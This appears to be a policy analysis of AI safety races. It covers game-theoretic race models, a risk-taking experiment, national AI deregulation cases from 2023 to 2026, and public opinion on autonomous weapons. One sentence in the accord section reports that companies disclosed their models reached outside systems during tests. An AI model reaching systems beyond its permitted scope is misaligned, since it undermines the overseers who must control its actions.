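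The researchers also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how often they chose unsafe development. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not significantly predict behaviour in the race. The estimates are consistent with only a modest effect, with the odds of an unsafe choice at most about 1.3 times as high for participants who took the riskiest gamble as for those who took the safest.

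The opponent's previous choice mattered more. If the opponent had chosen unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This result comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. In another analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

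The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which both had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct than that they have a general fear of falling behind.

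### Whether participants can stand in for states

Participants playing for £2 differ from governments in ways that could change the result in either direction. A government can consult experts, negotiate with its rival and take years to decide. The participants had two minutes per choice and could not talk to each other or sign an agreement, so they may have raced more than states would. But they also had no army, no voters afraid of decline and no reason to hate their opponent, so states that are much more hostile to each other might race harder.

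The experiment also leaves out public tolerance. Each player decided alone and bore the whole setback, whereas a government decides for millions of people who may disagree with it. Players' personal taste for gambling did not predict their choices. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a country's conduct in a race from its people's general attitude to risk, but it doesn't show that national tolerance has no effect on policy.

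The rule that only winners could suffer a setback also matters. A player who was behind had little to lose by taking risks, because a setback was possible only if they went on to win. A country that deploys unsafe robotaxis, by contrast, suffers the deaths they cause even if it loses the race.

The reaction to a rival's last move seems most likely to carry over from experiments to officials and companies, because it doesn't depend on human anxiety. Officials and companies also watch what competitors do and have reasons to match it. Even so, an experiment with students or online volunteers can only show that such a reaction is possible under certain rules. Establishing whether governments react this way requires evidence from their own decisions.

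### Long races and safety that sells

Competitors are more or less tempted to cut safety depending on how long the race lasts. Han and colleagues distinguish short races, in which a large final prize is close, from long ones, in which competitors rely mainly on what they earn along the way.

In their short race, unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. They would all be better off being safe if *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or

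*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

Whether safe conduct spreads is a separate matter. Let two safe developers who share the prize get 1 each. A safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 2*v* against a safe rival and *v* against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by 1 − *p*. If both kinds of rival are equally common, safe conduct does better when 1 > 3*v*(1 − *p*), or

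*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

At *v* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, competitors end up acting unsafely, which leaves them all worse off, and a rule would help them. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make them careful. Below 33%, they gain from speed, although this counts only their own welfare, not that of people a failure might hurt. The range in which they need a rule widens as the number of competitors grows.

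In a long race, safe developers tend to win, partly because customers may discover which products are unsafe and refuse to use them. In the example Han and colleagues use, each round brings 4 units of sales and precautions cost 1. If nobody discovers unsafe products, the example's payoffs imply that a safe developer does better only when the chance of a setback is above about 64%. If customers discover half of them, a safe developer does better even with no chance of a setback. In some long races developers are too careful, and Han and colleagues find that encouraging faster innovation would make them better off.

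The same effect is easy to add to the basic race. Suppose a team wins back a fraction *m* of the ground it loses to precautions, because customers or regulators prefer a safer product. To overtake, the follower now has to give up more safety, Δ ÷ (1 − *m*) instead of Δ, and the leader can hold

*s* = Δ ÷ (*e*(1 − *m*))

With the earlier numbers and *m* = 0.5, the leader can maintain complete safety even if the follower's public doesn't mind disaster (*d* = 0). If safety gains a developer as much as it loses, countries have no reason to compete by lowering it. Driverless cars may be close to this case. Cruise lost its whole driverless business after one badly handled crash, while Waymo, with a better record, kept expanding. A rival country that lowered its safety rules to compete with Waymo might only help its own companies repeat Cruise's mistake. Buyers find it harder to judge the safety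 of a general-purpose AI model, particularly if the danger is to other people.

### When danger slows or stops a race

In the basic race, a close follower always makes the leader less safe, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that it may not if states can wait until they understand a technology better. In their model, a laggard that is very weak or only moderately hostile waits, because a gamble is unlikely to be worth the risk. A hostile laggard with a fair chance of success gambles. If it catches up, it may become more careful, since it can get the same performance more safely. The chance of disaster can therefore be lower when two hostile states are level than when one is somewhat behind.

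Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back as long as each use of the most powerful version available has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Below 17%, both states use it at every stage. A small improvement, say from 18% to 16%, could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, while a large improvement would lower it. A more tolerant public could have much the same effect as a small safety improvement, by making its government willing to use a system it would otherwise leave alone.

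*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If the harm from catastrophe is large enough compared with the prize, both pause out of self-interest. If it is small enough, both race. At levels in between, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The model assumes that both states consider catastrophe equally harmful, so a laggard that takes more risk need not have a more tolerant public. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but readers can check that the four outcomes follow from the model's assumptions.

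High danger can turn a race into a coordination problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models two firms whose technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. Either firm can stop for good and keep earning from what it has built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

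A firm in this model keeps going while an advance raises its profits at a faster rate than it adds danger. In one example, the danger starts at λ and grows by a factor of *e*^0.4 for each unit of progress (here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity). Profits grow at a rate of 0.3 from better technology and 0.5 from the contest for market share. The furthest the firms will go is

(1 ÷ 0.4) × ln(0.8 ÷ λ)

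If λ is 0.2, they stop after at most about 3.5 units of progress, compared with about 1 if they weren't competing for market share. They stop by 1.7 if λ is 0.4, and never start if it is 0.8 or more. They therefore stop earlier when the danger (λ) is greater, and later when they compete.

These results hold only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and trusts it to act rationally. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain, because the first to stop falls behind while its rival continues unaware. In a simpler version with constant incentives, too little trust always leads to disaster. In the model, the firms also face the same danger and know it. If one government thought the danger much smaller than the other did, the more cautious government could no longer count on its rival to stop too. Differences in risk perception or tolerance could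 then undo the restraint that high danger would otherwise produce.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where firms choose their speed while safety research advances in the background. Firms race perpetually if risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased systems can do, because competitors who meet repeatedly can slow down together if each can see that the other has done so. In the basic race, where knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, teams choose only once, so they can learn how close the rival is but cannot respond to its restraint.

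### Harm at home and shared harm

All these models assume that a disaster harms both sides, except for the setbacks in the experiment and the main version of the model by Han and colleagues. But many failures harm only the country that caused them. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the Second World War, when the American armed forces rushed new aircraft into service and accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. They find that their main results also hold for such domestic harm, but that when harm is shared, a state has an extra reason to take risks itself, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

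The extension with national tolerance shows another difference. If a disaster hurts only the country that caused it, a follower that stays behind is safe from the leader's mistakes. Suppose it then gets 0, neither prize nor harm. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), with no deduction for disaster, and the leader can hold

*s* = (Δ(1 + *d*) + *d*) ÷ (*e* + *d*)

With Δ = 0.3, *e* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5, the limit is about 0.86 when the harm stays in the leader's country, compared with 0.75 when it is shared. The follower has more reason to hold back when the harm is domestic, because staying behind then protects it completely rather than partly. If the follower's public doesn't mind disaster at all, the limit is 0.5 in both cases. The follower's tolerance therefore makes a larger difference when the harm is domestic, and the people this tolerance endangers all live in the leader's country.

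Shared harm creates a separate problem because each competitor counts only its own losses when deciding how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this problem from the contest for the prize. In its main scenario, three AI laboratories race through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound them all to the speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. These figures are illustrations built on another group's scenario, not forecasts. If only one laboratory adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down only partly, and the industry would get much less of the benefit. A single country's strict rules would probably achieve similarly little against a danger that its rivals could also cause.

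Most of the pressures that lower safety in these models are weak for driverless cars. The harm is local, the race is long, a good safety record helps to sell rides, and a country that loses can still use foreign cars. If the loser still gets four-fifths of the prize (*e* = 0.2), a gap of 0.2 lets the leader be completely safe even if the follower's public is indifferent to accidents. The most advanced AI systems can cause harm across borders, and some governments believe that the winner will gain power over everyone else. One country's tolerance is therefore more likely to lower another's safety in advanced AI than on the roads, where researchers have measured tolerance best.

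## Whether governments have weakened AI rules to compete

Race models show that one country's willingness to take risks could lower another's safety. Governments have rewritten their AI rules many times since 2023 and usually explained why, so the record can be checked for evidence that this has happened.

### Four tests

A regulatory race to the bottom should leave four kinds of evidence:

1. A rival's rules were already lighter when the government relaxed its own.
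2. Officials gave competition with that rival as a reason.
3. Protection fell overall, counting any rules the government added.
4. Companies or investment had moved to places with lighter rules.

The most important evidence that a government weakened its rules to compete is timing, since it cannot react to something that has not happened yet. Official reasons are easier to fake, because a government that wants to please an industry or undo its predecessor's work can cite competition with China. Governments may start competing to keep companies before any have moved, but if none has, the fear of losing them may have little basis.

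### What happened with pollution and labour standards

Researchers have looked for races to weaken regulation among American states, which compete for factories and enforce many federal pollution laws themselves. Neal Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found signs of one in surface mining, where states eased enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors but did not tighten it when they were laxer. David Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced three federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. These states also responded to their competitors, but they tightened enforcement as well as easing it, which looks more like imitation than undercutting.

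Companies sometimes move to avoid strict rules. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on Industrial Activity* (2002) estimated that American counties under strict air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years compared with counties under lighter ones. Some of those jobs may have moved only to a neighboring county. The effect seems weaker between countries. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have little effect on a country's competitiveness.

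The evidence for a race is stronger for labour standards. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati, 2013) compared 148 countries between 1985 and 2002. When standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too, and this was clearer in enforcement than in the laws themselves. A government can keep a strict law but send fewer inspectors. The same could happen with AI, but most AI laws are so new that there is hardly any enforcement to measure.

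### When strict rules spread instead

Competition can also raise standards. David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's rules on car exhaust. California's market is so large that carmakers would rather meet its rules than leave. Once they have designed a cleaner car, they have less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere. Other states later adopted California's standards.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar effect in the European Union, which she called the Brussels effect. It depends on a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and customers who cannot move away to escape those rules. Selling one product everywhere must also be cheaper for companies than making a separate version for Europe.

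AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so European rules on how companies test a model could improve it for everyone, but companies can cheaply switch off a feature for European users. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of unpredictable regulation. A year later it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

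Trade can also raise labour standards. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, studied 90 developing countries and found that those exporting to countries with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. Whether competition raises or lowers labour standards therefore depends partly on whether a country is trying to attract factories or foreign customers.

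### The United States loosens federal rules

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to Abiri, the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to "American technological leadership". A week later David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote that a new Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, showed Trump was right to revoke the order. He said Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

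The dates do not support the claim that Trump revoked Biden's AI order in response to China. China had adopted binding rules for generative AI in July 2023, three months before Biden issued the order. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked it, so the model cannot have prompted the decision. Republicans had already promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Rivalry with China may have made the repeal easier to defend, but the party also had domestic reasons for it.

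The administration then tried to limit state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The House had already voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order described a race with adversaries and said that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Six months later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) justified the order by the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that results from different state laws, a reason that would apply even if China had no AI industry.

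The executive order, which could not itself repeal state laws, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority.

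Colorado is the clearest case of weakened protection. Its 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters like hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a version based mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But the pressure came from the federal government and a company, so Colorado was not trying to undercut another state.

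Since a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed, proposals in Congress have moved toward stronger protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. In November, Trahan called for federal minimum standards that would let states keep more protective laws. None of these proposals has become law.

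Abroad, the US administration has also argued against common rules. The first international AI summit, in Britain in 2023, was about safety. Kratsios (2026) recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vice President Vance had used the 2025 Paris summit to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the "rejection of global governance" as part of American policy. This opposition makes an agreement to maintain standards less likely, whether or not it lowers any country's standards today.

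### China softens a draft

China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and the final version in July. Abiri reports that the final version dropped a blanket requirement for a licence in advance and a clause that made companies responsible for the truth of everything their models produced. Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous". The United States had no binding federal rules on such models at the time, so China already faced a rival with lighter rules when it relaxed its draft.

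It is harder to establish whether the rivalry caused the change. The measures state that China gives equal weight to development and security, and do not mention the United States. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But the Chinese government does not publish its internal debates, and, as Abiri notes, scholars have to infer its motives from speeches and revisions. Officials may simply have realised that no developer could guarantee that a language model would always tell the truth.

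The final rules were still stricter than what came before. Companies had to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, although approvals became faster once companies knew what documents to submit. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration. Much of this control protects the Communist Party from criticism and does little to protect the public from dangerous systems, so strict Chinese rules are not always safety rules. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but that year the government dropped a general AI law from its legislative plan.

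### The European Union postpones

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and places detailed duties on high-risk ones, such as systems that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Companies will have to manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight. The first of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

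The European Commission gave competition as one of its reasons for the change. When it proposed the change in November 2025, it promised that businesses would spend "less time on administrative work and compliance". The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, complained that companies were "often held back by layers of rigid rules". The Commission had said in April 2025 that it wanted Europe to lead in AI, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed regulation for part of Europe's technological lag in a 2024 report on European competitiveness.

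The Commission also had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late and several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. A company could have faced fines without knowing exactly what the rules required. These problems would have justified some delay even if the United States had kept Biden's order.

The evidence that companies left Europe because of the AI Act is weak. Draghi's report counted 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of a billion dollars, 40 of which had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. But the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024. Abiri cites Bradford's argument that Europe lags mainly because of fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If Bradford is right,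 lighter AI rules will bring few of these companies back.

The EU tightened other rules at the same time. The Digital Omnibus banned apps that use AI to create nude images of real people without their consent. On 2 August 2026, as scheduled, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has therefore lowered protection, at least until December 2027, for people affected by high-risk systems, but it has kept the duties most relevant to catastrophic risks.

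### Japan, South Korea and Britain

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it relies on existing laws for punishment. The official outline says the law is needed because Japan lags in developing and using AI and because many of its people are anxious about the technology. In early 2024 a working group of the ruling party had proposed a stricter law, with binding duties and penalties for developers of the most powerful models. But Japan previously had only voluntary guidelines, so the law that passed did not reduce protection.

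South Korea also cited competition, but it made its rules stricter. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists "national competitiveness" among its aims. It requires labels on AI-generated content, risk management for systems that can seriously affect people's lives or rights, and safety measures for the largest models. Enforcement is light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) and a government promise not to impose any fines for at least a year. Even so, Korean companies face more duties than they did in 2025, whereas a race to the bottom would have reduced them.

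Britain had no AI rules to weaken, but it has delayed introducing them. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration, and in June it reported a further delay while ministers prepared a broader bill. Abiri adds that officials worried about scaring off investment. The February report relied on unnamed sources, but the reaction it describes almost exactly matches the argument's prediction.

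Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a group that supports start-ups, in which 43% of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Britain had no AI law at the time, so such a law cannot have been the reason. In evidence to Parliament, Tech Nation pointed to shortages of specialists and of capital for growing companies.

### American states add rules

California moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of very large models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. Since January 2026 large developers have had to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who report safety concerns. California is home to many of these companies, so it had more to lose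 than most states if they left.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. From January 2027, the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The EU could fine a company of that size about fifteen times as much.

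The California effect can also weaken a law, as it did in New York. Legislators had originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but Hochul insisted on changes that brought the law closer to California's. The final law was stronger than having no law, but weaker than the bill the legislature had passed.

Illinois went further than either state with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. None of the three states waited for China or the EU to adopt the same rules, and New York and Illinois acted after Trump had ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The largest American developers therefore have more legal duties to manage catastrophic risk than when Trump took office, even though the federal government imposes fewer requirements.

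### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for machines more capable than people.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use. A separate internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The accord followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

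The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories disagree about what should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord is compatible with either view, since it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

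The accord removed no existing safety rule, so it is not itself deregulation. It could still weaken protection if Congress treated it as a substitute for law. It also does not limit speed, which drives the race in Gan's model. If the audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model's main scenario would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up, so a competitor could sign such an accord and keep racing.

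### How the cases score

| Change | Rival's rules already lighter | Competition a stated reason | Protection lower | Companies had moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US revokes Biden's order, 2025 | No, China's were stricter | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| US acts against state laws, 2025–26 | Not China's | Yes | In Colorado | No evidence |
| China softens its draft, 2023 | Yes | Not in the measures | No, the final rules added duties | No evidence |
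| EU postpones high-risk duties, 2026 | Yes | Yes, along with late standards | Yes, for a time | Yes, but mostly before the AI Act |
| Japan's AI law, 2025 | Yes, after Biden's order fell | Yes | No | No evidence |
| South Korea's Basic Act, 2026 | Yes, in the US | Yes | No, it rose | No evidence |
| UK delays its bill, 2025 | Yes, in the US | According to press reports | No, but a promised rule is missing | Some founders considered it |

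No case clearly passes all four tests. The EU comes closest, but its delay can also be explained without competition. The United States, whose officials talk most about racing, loosened its federal rules when those of China, its main rival, were stricter. US officials may have been reacting to a mistaken belief that China had few rules and would not hesitate. Such a mistake can start a race, but correcting it might be enough to slow the race.

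The British and Japanese cases suggest that competition works mainly by preventing new rules. A test that counts only weakened or repealed rules will miss planned laws that governments abandoned. This is a serious gap, because most countries had no AI-specific rules to weaken. It is uncertain, however, whether Japan or Britain would have passed a strict law if the United States had done so.

### Whether public tolerance drove the changes

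The American public did not ask for federal deregulation. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

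*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow AI development, and 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. The poll did not make respondents choose between safety and beating China, so it cannot show which they would give up.

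Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 41% of Americans expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far, with more than a third unsure. In all 50 states, more people worried about too little regulation than about too much. Only a few states have passed laws on the most powerful models, so opinion alone does not explain which ones acted. California and New York have large technology industries and Democratic governments, which probably mattered more than how their residents felt about risk.

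Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier surveys in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and found that support for regulating AI rose between 2020 and 2022, from 57% to 66% in the United States and from 66% to 80% in Britain. British ministers delayed their AI bill even though, in September 2023, 60% of Britons thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% thought it was doing too much.

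Politicians can ignore a majority on a subject that decides few votes. A voter may want strict AI rules and still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration, while an AI company will pay lobbyists to track a single clause. In July 2023, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves, but most Americans also doubted that officials understood the technology well enough. Opponents of regulation can appeal to this doubt about officials even if most people also distrust the executives.

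Countries where the public is enthusiastic about AI do not reliably have lighter rules either. People in China are among the most enthusiastic, and their government requires companies to register and assess chatbots before release. South Koreans are enthusiastic too, and their country has adopted one of the broadest AI laws outside Europe. India, where excitement is also high, chose guidelines over a new law in November 2025, although it was one of the few countries where people leaned towards regulation when an Ipsos and Google survey made them choose. Japan fits the argument best, since its public is calm and its law has no fines, but the government cited public anxiety as a reason for having a law at all.

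The same pattern appears within the United States, where the public is nervous about AI but the federal government has removed safety rules while several state governments have added them. Public tolerance may limit what a government is willing to do, particularly after a disaster, but it did not determine the direction of policy in 2025 and 2026.

### The debate over deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri describes giving up safety rules for speed as a strategy of winning first and tidying up later. He doubts that a lead would last, because knowledge spreads as developers publish models, researchers change jobs, and training becomes cheaper. Each country that drops its safeguards therefore faces the same unsafe technology in its rivals' hands within months.

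A defender of racing can answer that even a few months' lead may be valuable. If a country's companies are the first to build a model that finds software flaws, the country can repair its own systems before others have the same tool. Abiri accepts that a short lead could be worth having if it brought decisive benefits, but he thinks deregulation gives adversaries dangerous abilities too soon afterwards. The repair example also partly supports his case, because the lead helps only if the developer keeps the model secure and shares it with the right people, and rules could require both.

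Abiri also argues that good regulation need not slow companies down, but his evidence is mixed. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%, but the firms that join may be unusually well prepared. The American drug regulator reduced its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set it deadlines and let it charge companies fees. This is a good argument for funding regulators properly, but those figures exclude the years of trials that a company must complete before the review begins. Abiri also cites a finding that 57% of institutional investors see clear regulation as the main driver of growth, which comes from a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

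The strongest argument for lighter rules concerns small companies. Abiri himself reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain loans. A start-up with ten employees would struggle to comply with fifty different state AI laws. But legislators can exempt small companies, as New York did, and the developers whose models could cause a catastrophe can afford the lawyers they need to comply.

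The complaint about fifty different state laws is reasonable, but one strict national law would end the confusion just as well as a lenient one. Trahan's federal floor would not end it, because states could still pass stricter rules, so Congress has to choose between uniform rules and letting states experiment. Experiments could help show which rules work, which nobody yet knows. Uniform rules matter more if states regulate how a company trains a model, since it cannot easily train a separate one for Illinois.

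Waiting can also have advantages. A government that writes detailed rules too early may regulate technology that is already out of date, and the EU's missing standards show how hard it is to turn a general duty into instructions for engineers. However, some rules, such as a duty to report serious incidents, do not depend on such detail. Incident reports help officials learn what later rules should contain, and California and New York have both started by requiring them.

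In November 2026 Amodei proposed much stricter federal rules in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

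Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic could pay for mandatory testing more easily than a smaller competitor could. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would delay whichever company was ahead, often Anthropic itself, and give the others up to three months to catch up. Those others would include Chinese developers unless China agreed to the same wait. An American government that thinks a three-month lead is worth protecting will therefore object to the plan even if it believes Amodei is sincere.

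## Public tolerance and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after launch. Israel's Harpy, for instance, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon, even if it can fly and land by itself. Race models suggest that one country's risk tolerance is most likely to lower another's safety when harm crosses borders and losing is very damaging, and both conditions hold in war.

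### How people answer when asked

Ipsos has asked about fully autonomous weapons in three international surveys. Opposition to their use rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in December 2018, when Ipsos surveyed 18,795 adults in 26 countries, according to its *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). Two years later, a survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries again found 61% opposed, with 21% in favour. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) lists Sweden (76%), Turkey (73%) and Hungary (70%) as the most opposed. In 2018 the most opposed were Turkey (78%), South Korea (74%) and Hungary (74%).

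In the latest of these surveys, India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, with 56% in favour. The Indian sample was only 500 people, who were more urban, educated or affluent than Indians in general. The two later surveys were conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, and the question did not mention any military benefit.

Much of this opposition is based on principle rather than fear of accidents. Among opponents in the latest survey, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42% worried about technical failures. Someone who objects on principle would still object to a weapon that never made a mistake, so these figures are a poor measure of risk tolerance.

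A newer survey found less opposition. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, people rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention the least appropriate, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defence system, which probably sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent to seek out targets. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may also have changed minds since the Ipsos surveys.

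Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, and about half of that was due to differences in people's general attitudes. Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe. Support in Taiwan is hard to attribute to authoritarian government, since Taiwan is a democracy that fears a Chinese attack.

### How support changes with the circumstances

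The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested whether American opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the situation. In his experiments, people became more willing to use them when this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016), he concluded that it was too early to call the weapons contrary to the "public conscience". That phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that campaigners cite in support of a ban.

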